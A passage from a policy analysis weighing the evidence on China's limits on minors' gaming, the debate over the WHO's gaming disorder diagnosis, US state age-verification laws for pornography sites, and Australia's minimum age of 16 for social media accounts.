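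The two studies also measured different behaviour. A teenager who cut back from an hour every evening to weekends only has obeyed the 2021 rule, but he never counted as a heavy player. The minors who played for more than four hours a day, whom the government was presumably most worried about, may have been the most eager to borrow an account. In that case the rule would have mostly restricted moderate players. Wang's survey didn't measure how long people played, so it can't show whether this happened.

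Wang's working paper *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming* estimates that revenue from iPhone games rated for ages nine and over fell by about 12% after the 2021 rule, relative to apps other than games. Revenue from games rated for 12 and over did not change significantly. Revenue from book apps rose by about 23%, and revenue from social media apps may also have risen, but that estimate isn't statistically significant. Revenue is a poor measure of children's behaviour, since adults do most of the spending, and Wang's survey found no clear increase in reading or in watching short videos. The Cato Institute cites a survey in which 59% of teenage players turned to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, though some of them may already have been using it heavily before the rule.

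### Whether playing less did any good

The Chinese government restricted games to make children healthier, and many parents hoped for better grades. Wang found neither improvement in the first year. Children may have slept slightly less. Wang puts the loss at about three minutes a night, but the averages in the paper imply about 17. Neither figure is good evidence of harm, because the survey covered many outcomes and the change in sleep is not statistically significant after correcting for that.

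Wang also looked for an effect on grades, using a second dataset of results from a practice university entrance exam that 19,203 final-year pupils in the city of Binzhou sat in January 2022. A pupil who turned 18 in September had been free to play for most of the term, while one who turned 18 in January had only just become free. If gaming hurts results, scores should fall more steeply with age after 18. They did, and in the simplest version of the analysis a term of freedom to play lowered scores by about 0.11 standard deviations. In the district with the best internet coverage, the figure was about 0.2.

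These estimates are imprecise and vary considerably with the method, and Wang concludes that the limits have no robust effect on test scores. The evidence from older students is better. Barwick and colleagues, whose 2024 study Wang discusses, used the random assignment of Chinese university students to shared rooms. Students who spent more time on their phones got lower grades and lower starting salaries, and their habits spread to their room-mates. Barwick and colleagues estimate that extending the three-hour limit to university students would modestly raise their initial earnings.

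The benefits may also take longer than a year to appear. A 12-year-old who never gets into the habit of playing every night may be better off at 20, but no study has followed children for that long. The long-term costs are uncertain too, because children who play together after school may be keeping up friendships that matter to them later.

In the net-gain formula, the rule seems to have achieved a fairly large *r*, but that helps only if *h* is large too. Wang's results suggest that for the average 16-year-old, an hour less online prevented little harm that a survey could detect. The fall in happiness is what one would expect if pupils had lost something they enjoyed, though the published paper calls this evidence only suggestive. The results are weak evidence about the few players who were seriously harming themselves, and those players are the main reason for having a rule.

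China could have learned more by starting the 2021 rule a year later in half the provinces. Because it introduced the rule everywhere on the same day, Wang had to compare minors with slightly older pupils rather than with children their own age in other provinces.

### A diagnosis for gaming

Both countries justified their limits as protection from addiction, but scientists disagree about whether gaming can be addictive in the way that a drug is. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association listed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition that needed more study. The World Health Organization (WHO) went further and included "gaming disorder" in the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases, which its member states adopted in May 2019. A person has the disorder if they

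- have lost control over their gaming,
- put it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and
- carry on or play even more despite negative consequences.

The pattern must also seriously impair their life at home, school, work or elsewhere, normally for at least a year. The definition does not mention hours. Zendle and colleagues cite interviews in which disordered players described games as interfering with what they wanted from life, while people who played esports intensively described games as part of what they wanted, and a limit on hours treats both groups alike.

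In 2017, before the WHO adopted its proposed diagnosis of gaming disorder, the games scholar Espen Aarseth and more than two dozen colleagues asked it to withdraw the proposal. They thought that the research was poor, that the diagnosis relied too heavily on criteria for drugs and gambling, and that experts had not agreed on the symptoms. They also expected that worried parents would take healthy children to be treated, that millions of children who play games as part of a normal life would be stigmatised, and that researchers would try to confirm the disorder instead of asking whether it existed.

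Antonius van Rooij led a second paper in 2018, after most of the published replies had supported the WHO. He and his co-authors accepted that some people have serious gaming-related problems and that a diagnosis might help them. But they argued that a new disorder should require very strong evidence, and that clinicians should find out whether treating an underlying problem, such as depression or social anxiety, would be enough. They urged the WHO to "err on the side of caution" by postponing the diagnosis. Supporters of the diagnosis also defended it as a precaution.

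Clinicians replied that they were already treating patients with gaming problems. Susumu Higuchi and colleagues, who work at a hospital in Japan, supported the diagnosis for this reason, and in 2018 Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and many co-authors argued that health services need one to plan and pay for treatment. Joël Billieux and colleagues answered the point about healthy children by stressing that the diagnosis requires serious impairment, so a keen player who is doing fine does not qualify. On this view, a strict definition could protect ordinary players by distinguishing them from people who are ill.

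### What has happened since

The clinicians were at least partly right about treatment. England's health service opened its first clinic for gaming disorder in October 2019, a few months after the WHO's members adopted the diagnosis. That year, Klaus Wölfling and colleagues published a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy in 143 German and Austrian men with gaming or internet addiction. Of those who had the therapy, 69% recovered, compared with 24% of those on a waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, since patients on it know they are not being treated, but the gap is large. But the researchers had recruited and treated these men before the diagnosis existed, and Japan had a specialist clinic by 2011. The diagnosis probably made treatment easier to fund, but clinicians could treat patients without it.

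Aarseth and colleagues were right that researchers would find it hard to tell who is ill. Yang and colleagues cite estimates that 3.3% of people in general, 4.6% of adolescents and 17% of Chinese adolescents have gaming disorder. Their own study put a third of its participants in an "addiction group" based on ten questions about smartphones. The teenagers in this group played for an average of 3.5 hours a week, or about half an hour a day. Many of them would surely not meet the WHO's definition, though a questionnaire can be a sensible way to find people to interview.

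The same study shows how such a label can make a policy look effective. The addiction group's average score fell from 41 to 30 in a year, below the threshold for addiction, while the other group's hardly changed. But people chosen for an unusually high score tend to score lower the next time, even without any intervention. The average for all participants fell by only about three points, from 27 to 24.

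There is less evidence on stigma, and it gives the objectors only partial support. In an online experiment that Cody Galanis and colleagues published in 2023, people who read descriptions of players judged one whose gaming was causing serious problems much more harshly than a casual one, but calling the problem "gaming disorder" made little difference. If people generally react this way, most of the stigma comes from the behaviour and would exist without the diagnosis. But the participants had no personal connection to the players, so the experiment can't show whether a father who has heard of gaming disorder sees his own son differently, or whether the son stops telling his friends how much he plays.

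A diagnosis meant for a small minority has also helped to justify identity checks on everyone who plays online games in South Korea, including adults. Korean ministries disagreed in 2019 over the WHO's decision, partly because some officials feared for an important industry, according to Korea Economic Institute's *Arguments for Individual Choice Gains Traction*. The curfew ended soon afterwards, but the identity checks stayed, and the Constitutional Court upheld them in November 2025. Open Net Korea's *Minors’ Digital Rights Trapped in State Paternalism* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the checks, reports that the majority cited the WHO's classification and argued that minors are more vulnerable to addiction because they have less self-control. The dissenting opinion objected that nobody had established whether excessive gaming directly causes the harms attributed to it.

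A ban may create stigma without any diagnosis, by turning ordinary players into rule-breakers. Xiao calls Chinese minors who played beyond the 2019 limits "counterplayers", though many of them were doing what teenagers elsewhere do openly after school. Nobody appears to have measured whether they now hide their gaming, or whether teenagers who have lost control of it are less willing to ask for help when that means admitting they have been using a parent's account.

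## Age checks for adult websites in the United States

South Korea checks the identity of adult gamers because companies can't identify children without checking everyone. American states face the same problem with online pornography. On 1 January 2023 Louisiana began requiring pornographic websites to verify that visitors are at least 18. By September 2026 at least 27 states had passed such laws, according to *State laws for adult content* (2026), a list kept by AVPA, the trade body for age-verification companies.

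Few people dispute that pornography can harm children, but nobody has established how many it harms or how badly, so these laws are precautionary. For viewers in general, *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) cites studies that link pornography to sexual violence, others that dispute the link, and some that suggest benefits.

### What the laws require

Most of the laws resemble Louisiana's and apply to commercial websites where about a third or more of the material is pornographic, which excludes most social media. These sites can no longer rely on visitors ticking a box to say they are over 18. Texas can seek up to $10,000 a day from a site that breaks its law, and up to $250,000 more if minors gain access.

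Websites and the companies they hire use several methods of age assurance:

- *Identity documents.* The visitor uploads a picture of a driving licence or passport, sometimes with a live picture of their face to match.
- *Transactional data.* A company looks for records, such as a mortgage or a job, that suggest the visitor is an adult.
- *Face estimation.* Software guesses the visitor's age from a picture. It can't reliably tell 17 from 18, so a cautious site sets the pass mark higher and asks young-looking adults for more proof.
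- *Email estimation.* A company searches databases for signs that the owner of an email address is an adult.
- *Digital credentials.* A phone stores a digital driving licence and can confirm that its owner is over 18 without giving a name or date of birth.

Liu and Scheffler's *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) examined the 25 state laws then in force. Sixteen explicitly accept ordinary identity documents and thirteen accept digital ones. Eighteen forbid companies to keep personal information after the check, and another five forbid them to keep it at any time. The most private methods are still uncommon. According to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026), most systems make people either identify themselves or send a picture of their face.

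### How the websites responded

Pornhub, the largest adult website, blocked adults as well as minors in most of these states. It stayed open in Louisiana, where it uses an outside verification company, and in Ohio, where it argues that the law doesn't apply to it. The next two largest free video sites, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Their parent company is in the Czech Republic, and it was unclear whether states could sue it. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pornhub had more to lose because it was better known and had already faced a scandal over videos of child abuse.

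Smaller sites mostly seem to have ignored the laws too. In August 2025, researchers for Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* visited the million most popular websites from three states, looking for software from 30 age-check companies. They found it on 14.8% of self-labelled adult sites when visiting from Texas and 13.7% when visiting from Georgia. The true shares are higher, because the researchers could not detect checks that appear only after login or that sites run themselves. Even so, teenagers in Texas could evidently still visit many adult sites without an age check.

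States have continued to require age checks. Missouri's attorney general imposed them by regulation in 2025, and Pornhub had already left the state by the time a similar statute took effect in August 2026 (Kellogg, 2026, *Age verification law for porn sites now in effect in Missouri*). That month, Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, rejected Pornhub's call to reconsider her state's law and promised more scrutiny (Mckendry, 2026, *Murrill*).

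### The Supreme Court's ruling

The pornography industry's trade association challenged the Texas law as a violation of free speech. In June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid proving their age first, so the law burdens their speech only incidentally. The law therefore had to pass only "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but does not require it to be the least restrictive option. The challengers had argued that filters on children's devices would restrict adults less, but the majority said this would not matter even if filters worked better.

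Justice Elena Kagan dissented. She agreed that states have a compelling interest in keeping pornography from children, and thought the Texas law might survive a stricter test. But she wanted Texas to show that no other approach would protect children equally well while interfering less with adults.

The majority's test leaves out much of what the net-gain formula counts. Under the test, a court considers, among other things, whether the state would protect children "less effectively" without the law, which would be true even if the law kept only a few children away. The court also doesn't have to find out where users go instead.

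The ruling may not extend far beyond pornography. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that obscenity is the only kind of speech for which the court has let legislatures set different limits for adults and minors. In 2011 the court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children.

### Where 100 hours of viewing went

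The best evidence on what users did comes from Brown and colleagues, who had browsing records for 2022 to 2024 from about 550,000 panel members who had let the research company Comscore track a phone or computer. Many of those who wanted to get around the blocks could use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location from a website by sending their traffic through a computer somewhere else. Comscore already knew where its panel members lived, so it could record a Texan's visit to Pornhub even if a VPN made the visit appear to come from California.

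The researchers used staggered difference-in-differences. As in Wang's study of Chinese pupils, they subtracted the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected one. If average viewing fell by 1 minute a week in a state that lost Pornhub and by 0.2 in states that kept it, they would attribute 0.8 minutes to the loss. Anything that affects the whole country, such as a holiday, cancels out. "Staggered" means that the 15 states in the study were affected at different times, so a state that still had Pornhub could be compared with one that had just lost it. The method assumes that viewing would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which is plausible here because their viewing had followed similar trends in the 16 weeks before.

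In the second month after a shutdown, time on Pornhub was down by 54%, but time on all adult sites was down by only 8% (about 5% to 11%, allowing for error). For the 25 most popular sites, the researchers could break down the earlier viewing by what happened to it.

| What happened to each 100 hours of earlier viewing | Hours |
|---|---|
| Was already on sites that never complied | 50 |
| Continued on sites that complied, which the researchers attribute to VPNs | 30 |
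| Moved from sites that complied to sites that didn't | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

These are shares of time, and the shares of people may be quite different.

The figure for VPNs is the least certain. Brown and colleagues had no direct record of VPN use, so they counted all the time left on compliant sites as circumvention. More than half of that time was on sites smaller than Pornhub. Some of these sites let in adults who passed an age check, and others may not have started checking until after the data end, since the researchers classified sites partly by how they behaved in May 2026. The researchers thought few people had got in by proving their age, because Pornhub had closed to nearly everyone and accounted for "the vast majority" of time on compliant sites, but in their data its share was only 59% before the shutdowns. Circumvention may therefore have been well below 30 hours. The estimate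 of how much viewing stopped doesn't depend on how much of the remaining time was circumvention.

The panel also excludes minors and misses private browsing, and 87% of its devices were desktop or laptop computers, although Pornhub says 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. The researchers followed each state for only about two months. Some of the ten hours that stopped may have moved to pornography on social media, because time on Reddit and TikTok appears to have risen, though these estimates are imprecise. Still, viewing fell by no more than 15% in any group the researchers examined, so most viewing would probably also have continued in a more representative panel.

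In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), Lang, Listyg and colleagues studied Google searches instead. They compared each state that passed a law with a "synthetic control", a mix of states without one, weighted to match its earlier search patterns. Three months after a law passed, searches for the largest compliant site were 51% lower, searches for its main noncompliant rival were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher.

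The two sites started from different numbers of searches, so the small gap between 51 and 48 doesn't show that nearly everyone switched. Google also infers a user's state from their apparent location, so a Texan who turns on a VPN disappears from the Texas figures, which exaggerates the fall. But the search data and the browsing records come from quite different sources, and they match in the direction of every change.

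### How harmful the alternative would have to be

The net-gain formula works for hours as well as users if harm is proportional to time. The viewing that stopped, *r*, is 10, and the viewing that moved, *s*, is also 10. The reduction in harm is *h*[10 - 10(*k* - 1)], or *h*(20 - 10*k*). Harm therefore falls only if an hour on the noncompliant sites is less than twice as harmful as an hour on the sites people left.

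The table shows the break-even harm if an hour of viewing is worth 1 to the viewer and the alternative sites are just as enjoyable. In the last column, the fixed costs are 5, as they would be if the trouble and worry of using a VPN took away a sixth of the value of the 30 hours of viewing that continued that way.

| Relative harm k | Effect on harm | Break-even harm, no fixed costs | Break-even harm, fixed costs of 5 |
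|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15h less | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 10h less | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 5h less | 2 | 3 |
| 1.8 | 2h less | 5 | 7.5 |
| 2 or more | no reduction | none | none |

Nobody seems to have measured *k*. XVideos and XNXX are the same kind of site as Pornhub and were already popular, which suggests a value near 1. But after the scandal in 2020, Pornhub removed every video from uploaders it had not verified. If its rivals are less careful, viewers who moved may see more videos filmed or posted without consent, and much of the harm from those videos falls on the people in them. A site that ignores age checks may also ignore other rules, but this is a guess.

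Brown and colleagues found no meaningful movement to sites outside the top 25, where the worst material might be. This is somewhat reassuring, but as with hydrocodone, a little movement to something much worse could matter. If nine of the ten hours went to sites as harmful as Pornhub and the tenth went to one 11 times as harmful, *k* would average 2 and the whole reduction in harm would disappear.

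### What adults lose

People who say in a survey that they support age checks may not complete one. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment* with 1,635 adults who had volunteered to watch clips from R-rated romantic films. Before seeing the clips, each volunteer had to pass an age check by AgeGuardian, a company the researchers had invented. The checks looked real, but no picture left the volunteer's device.

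| Check | Adults who completed it |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Email estimation | 86% |
| Face estimation | 51% |
| Government identity document | 23% to 27% |
| Government identity document with a live face check | 18% |

A promise to delete the document afterwards made no significant difference. The volunteers had little to lose by giving up, so people may be more willing to prove their age for a site they want to use. But the clips weren't pornography, and people may be less willing to prove their age for something more embarrassing. JustForFans, an adult platform, says that fewer than 5% of its visitors completed the check, according to *Online age verification is not the same as flashing your ID* by the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which opposes the laws.

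Counting these refusals overstates the forgone benefit. An adult who refuses to upload her driving licence can usually open another site within seconds. In the browsing records, people gave up altogether only about a fifth of the time they had spent on compliant sites. Compliant sites lose much more from the refusals, which gives other sites a reason to ignore the law.

Some adults can't complete an age check even if they are willing to. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation describes a woman who was living in Louisiana temporarily because of her partner's job in the Coast Guard. The state's system asked for a Louisiana identity document, which she didn't have.

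Adults who complete a check risk their privacy. The majority in the Texas case thought websites and verification companies had "every incentive to assure users of their privacy". Justice Kagan replied that a website might sell the information, or someone might hack or subpoena it. Both opinions came before researchers had looked closely at the companies. Researchers at Georgia Tech later examined Yoti, the most widely used one. Yoti probably collected enough technical detail to recognise a person's device, and it shared data with several other companies. When someone paid for a check by credit card, the payment company Stripe could learn which website they were trying to enter. Yoti says it has since fixed this.

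In October 2025 Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, disclosed that an intruder had broken into a customer service supplier's system. The intruder may have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to appeal a decision about their age. Age checks on adult websites carry a similar risk, although Discord is not a pornography site and these state laws did not cause the leak. Automated checks make mistakes, people appeal, and copies of their documents accumulate in customer service systems. A law that requires companies to delete documents after a check shortens the time in which someone can steal them, but can't eliminate it.

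A leak from an adult site would also reveal that a person watches pornography, and perhaps what kind. A teacher, or a married man who has told nobody that he is gay, could lose a great deal. The majority said that stigma had never been a reason to exempt the industry from valid regulation. That may be legally correct, but the formula has to include fear of exposure as a cost even if no leak happens.

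Enforcing age checks can burden people who never visit adult websites. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that governments will be tempted to ban or block VPNs, which many employers use to connect their staff. A federal judge temporarily blocked the part of a 2026 Utah law that targets companies that help residents get around the state's age checks (KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit*). Utah has begun enforcing the checks themselves (TechRadar's *Utah starts enforcing adult site age checks*).

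### Children and first exposure

Adults did nearly all the viewing in the browsing study, and the laws are not trying to stop them. Suppose, for illustration, that minors account for 5 of every 100 hours and respond as adults do. Then adults account for 9.5 of the ten hours that stop, and minors for the other half hour. Assume also that adult viewing does no harm, minors get no benefit from viewing, *k* is 1, and there are no fixed costs. The law is then worth having only if an hour of viewing harms a minor more than 19 times as much as it benefits an adult. Supporters could reasonably think the harm is that large, since many adults would barely miss an hour of pornography and a disturbing video may upset a nine-year-old for a long time.

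They also have a good reason to reject total hours as a measure. Among devices that visited adult sites at all, the heaviest third averaged 36.8 minutes a week, the middle third 1.9 and the lightest third 0.13. The heaviest third therefore accounted for about 95% of the time, so a law that kept everyone else away completely would reduce total viewing by only about 5%. A child who comes across a violent video and closes it after a minute would add almost nothing to the total. If most of the harm comes from seeing pornography too young, a law that delayed a child's first exposure from 10 to 13 could do a lot of good without reducing total hours much.

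It is unclear whether the laws have delayed children's first exposure to pornography. More than half of American children report having seen pornography before they turn 13, according to a 2023 Common Sense Media survey that Brown and colleagues cite. A ten-year-old is less likely than an adult to have a VPN, but can open XVideos without one. Social media is another common source. Among teenagers who deliberately watch pornography, 38% watch it every week on social media, compared with 44% on pornography sites.

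The browsing records offer only indirect and conflicting evidence about minors. Adults aged 18 to 24, probably the most like teenagers, cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But viewing on home computers fell more in households with children, as one would expect if some of the viewers were children who then gave up. No study seems to have measured the age of first exposure before and after a law. Researchers could still do so by surveying young teenagers, since the states began requiring age checks at different times.

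Supporters can also reply that most of the leakage comes from websites breaking the law, and that this is a reason to enforce it. Florida has sued XVideos and XNXX. If they complied, the barrier would cover far more viewing and *r* would probably rise. But so far, people leaving Pornhub have had these two large rivals to choose from, which may be why they didn't turn to obscure sites. Closing the rivals could raise *k*, even as it made pornography harder for a young child to find.

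Another proposal is to move the check to the device. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (2025), a conservative think tank, points out that Apple and Google make the operating systems on 99% of mobile devices and already verify many of their users' identities for purchases. A phone could send each website a signal showing only whether its owner is an adult. The owner would prove their age once, fewer companies would hold copies of their documents, and a VPN would not hide the signal. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, also favours checks on the device, which would shift much of the work to other companies. North Dakota has required device makers, operating systems and app stores to send such signals since August 2026.

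Even so, a website that ignores today's laws could ignore the signal, unless the device blocked the site. The signal would also be wrong whenever a child borrowed a parent's phone, much as Chinese children borrowed their parents' game accounts.

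## Australia's minimum age for social media

On 10 December 2025, Australia became the first country to set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on the major social media platforms. A law that keeps children away from pornography deprives them of little, since hardly anyone thinks it does them good. Social media is a harder case because most teenagers use it, often to keep up with friends.

The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, listed ten services it thought the rule covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Companies must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts, and the regulator told them that relying on the age a user gives would not be enough. The maximum fine was originally A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, but parents can't give permission for an account. The rule does not cover messaging services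 such as WhatsApp or online games such as Roblox.

Australia's minimum age restricts only accounts, so a 12-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in. She can't post or receive messages while logged out, which removes some of the danger, but her parents' controls also stop working, as YouTube complained before the rule took effect.

### The disagreement about harm

Parliament passed the law in November 2024, a few weeks after more than 140 academics and other experts argued in an open letter that a ban was too blunt an instrument. Researchers still disagreed about the harm from social media in 2026.

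The best-known case for restriction comes from Jonathan Haidt, an American social psychologist whose 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* blamed smartphones and social media for a rise in teenage depression. In a chapter for the *World Happiness Report 2026*, Haidt and Zach Rausch separated this historical claim from the simpler claim that the products aren't safe for children, which needs less evidence. Strangers use sexual pictures to extort teenagers, and nobody seriously disputes that this harms the victims. People disagree about how many children are harmed and whether ordinary scrolling makes the rest unhappy.

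Studies that follow children over time disagree on whether heavier social media use predicts later depression. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of nine or ten. When a child used social media more than was usual for that child, symptoms of depression tended to be slightly worse a year later. Children with more symptoms did not go on to use it more, which counts against the idea that depression leads children to use social media. But in January 2026, University of Manchester researchers reported that heavier use did not predict later anxiety or depression among about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14.

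Experiments are better at separating cause from effect, but most participants have been adults. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) studied about 35,000 American users and paid some of them to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.04, though the Instagram effect was larger among young women. But each participant left while their friends stayed. The benefit might be greater if everyone left together, because nobody would miss out. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) came closer to measuring this group effect by using the fact that Facebook reached American colleges one after another from 2004. They estimated that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations.

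Children may also lose something by staying off social media. Ben Singh and colleagues (2026) analysed surveys of about 100,000 Australian pupils and found that older pupils who used social media moderately tended to report better wellbeing than those who used it heavily or not at all. Teenagers without social media may be lonely for other reasons, so this is weak evidence that the platforms help.

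None of these studies gives a figure for under-16s that a government could compare with the break-even harm. Orben and colleagues planned a more direct test in Bradford, England, for late 2026. Their trial, with about 4,000 pupils, would limit social media use for whole year groups so that friends faced the same rules. They expected results in 2027, more than two years after the Australian vote.

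### The first three months

Before the rule took effect, the regulator planned an evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its academic partner. In November and December 2025 it surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and a parent of each. It surveyed about a quarter of them again in March and April 2026. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the results for the 803 children who were still under 16.

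| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played video games online every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

Fewer children had accounts at the second survey than at the first, but not many stopped using the platforms. Of every 100 children, 37 had an account at both surveys, 13 had one only at the first, and five had one only at the second. Ten of the 13 kept using restricted platforms without an account of their own, and three stopped.

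Most children who kept their accounts did not need an elaborate workaround. Of the 357 who still had an account, 50.2% said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had an account that gave their age as 16 or above, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Parents had helped 10.9%. Only 7.4% cited a VPN. VPNs seem to have been a much more common way round the American blocks on Pornhub.

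Some displacement occurred, though its cause is uncertain. Use of Pinterest, which the rule didn't cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, but use of Reddit, which it did cover, also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%. Use of Kick, a livestreaming site the rule also covered, rose from 0.2% to 1.1%, or from about two children in the sample to nine. Messaging rose most, and one parent said their daughter had set up a WhatsApp group with her friends before the rule began. Among girls, however, social media use stayed as frequent while messaging increased, so they seem to have added messaging without cutting back on social media. AI chatbot use did not change significantly.

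The evaluation had no comparison group, and the children were about four months older at the second survey. Children tend to use more social media as they get older, so the before-and-after figures may understate the rule's effect. A smaller study by the University of Newcastle in Australia, published in the *British Medical Journal*, followed 408 adolescents, some of them too old for the rule to apply. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), daily use held steady among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. If use among the younger groups would otherwise have risen too, the rule had a slightly larger effect than the figures suggest. Even so, more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms.

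Sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress and general wellbeing did not change. This is almost no evidence about whether social media harms children, because only 13% of children lost all their accounts. If losing them had improved those children's wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations, five times the effect of leaving Facebook in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the average for all children would have risen by only about 0.04. The regulator could not distinguish changes in average scores smaller than 0.09 from chance.

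65.4% of children said the rule had made no difference to them, 19.9% said its effect had been negative and 11.5% said it had been positive. Before it began, 43.8% had expected a negative effect. Children complained mostly about boredom and difficulty keeping in touch. Some losses would have been hard for Parliament to foresee. For example, one teenager with a job had worried about losing Snapchat because the staff used it to swap shifts.

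### What parents stopped noticing

Before the rule, 23.3% of the parents whose children used social media did not know about it. Three months later, the share was 33.3%. Among parents of 10- to 12-year-olds, the share rose from 35.4% to 49.1%. In the whole sample, about 35 fewer children used a restricted platform, and about 60 more used social media without their parents' knowledge.

Some children may have started hiding their use. One parent said the rule had "taught them to be sneaky". Some parents may have assumed the law had dealt with the problem and stopped checking. The eSafety Commissioner also suggests that publicity just before the rule began had made parents unusually attentive when they were first surveyed. But parents' awareness of messaging, gaming and AI chatbots did not change, so a general loss of attention is unlikely to be the reason.

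A child whose parents don't know she is on Instagram may be slower to tell them when a stranger threatens her there. Nobody has measured how often this happens. If it is common, the rule could increase the harm to children who keep using social media, an increase that the net-gain formula would include in *F*.

The loss of awareness also helps explain why an earlier survey made the rule look more successful. In figures the regulator released in March 2026, parents reported that the share of children with accounts had fallen from 49.7% to 31.3%. That 37% drop is nearly twice the 20% drop that children reported. A 20% drop would have taken the parents' figure to 39.9%. If parents' awareness of accounts fell as much as their awareness of use, the figure would have fallen further, to about 34.7%, which would account for more than half of the gap between the two surveys. The surveys covered different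 families, which may explain some of the rest.

### When friends stay

Teenagers who leave social media lose more if their friends stay on it than if their friends leave too. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* that this is why Australia's minimum age has had so little effect. Sunstein, the critic of the precautionary principle, is a co-author.

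An April version of *Why Bans Fail* reports a first survey of 507 Australians aged 14 to 18, about 230 of whom were young enough for the rule to apply. In the past week, 63.8% of the 14- and 15-year-olds had used a restricted platform, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms at the same rate as the older group, about 27% of the younger teenagers who would have used them were staying off. The revised paper puts this at about 25%. With so few respondents, the margin of error is roughly eight percentage points either way.

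This measure of adherence is stricter than the law. A 15-year-old who watched one YouTube video without logging in would count as not adhering, though the rule is not meant to prevent this. The estimate could also be too high, because older teenagers tend to use social media more anyway.

In a second survey, of 328 teenagers, the 14- and 15-year-olds said on average that 68% of their peers would have to comply with the minimum age before they would. They estimated that about 30% were complying, which was close to the actual share.

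Thresholds like these can create a tipping point. Imagine a school year of 100 pupils. Ten would stay off social media whatever the others did, and five more would if at least ten others did. Another 65 would stay off only if at least 70 did, and the last 20 never would. If 25 pupils were off the platforms at first, only 15 would be willing to stay off, so the number would fall and settle at 15. But if strict checks got 75 pupils off at once, 80 would be willing to stay off, and the number would rise to 80 without further pressure.

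These numbers are invented, but Bursztyn and colleagues calculated from their own data that adherence would be stable only at around 15%, and predicted that it would fall. Two months after the first survey, it had fallen to about 5%, further than their calculation implied. The two-thirds figure is a rough guide at best, because teenagers were guessing what they would do if most of their friends left, which few of them have experienced.

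Other evidence fits the explanation without proving it. Among 14- and 15-year-olds who thought none of their five closest friends still used the platforms, 15% had used one in the past week, compared with 86% of those who thought all five did. Friends influence each other, but people also choose friends with similar habits. Teenagers also saw those who complied as less popular, which makes it harder for staying off to become fashionable. One child told the regulator, "It's unfair just because I follow the rules I miss out."

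Bursztyn and colleagues discuss several ways to change these incentives, including time limits, rewards for individuals, and a rule based on school year instead of age. The school-year rule would let friends leave and return together, whereas an age limit divides a class every time somebody turns 16. Bursztyn runs and part-owns a company that makes digital wellness tools, and Duckworth advises it and holds a stake. The company had no role in the research, but it might benefit if governments decided that bans need to be paired with such tools.

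### Was the policy tested?

Defenders of the rule reply that companies have barely applied it. The regulator's evaluation takes the same view, and AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's statement that technology companies were "not doing enough to comply with the law". The companies say they are complying. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in August that it had removed access to more than 750,000 accounts. iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* reports that Meta later put the first-year total at 1.5 million.

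The number of accounts removed is a poor measure of the minimum age's effect. By June 2026, companies had removed more than five million accounts, but Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, and only about half of those in the regulator's survey had an account. Many of the removed accounts must have been duplicates or unused.

The defenders are right that the first three months are weak evidence of what a well-enforced rule would do. If half the children who kept accounts had not faced an age check on at least one platform, better checks should remove many more of them. The tipping-point argument even gives some support for stricter enforcement, because a push that got most teenagers off the platforms might last where a weaker one did not.

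Parliament chose to rely on companies that lose users by complying, so the difficulty of enforcement results from the policy's design. Few children have lost much so far because few have lost access. If platforms removed nearly all underage users, more children would turn to VPNs or to services outside the rule, more would lose touch with friends, and many more adults would have to prove their age. Supporters who count the benefits of strict enforcement should count these drawbacks too.

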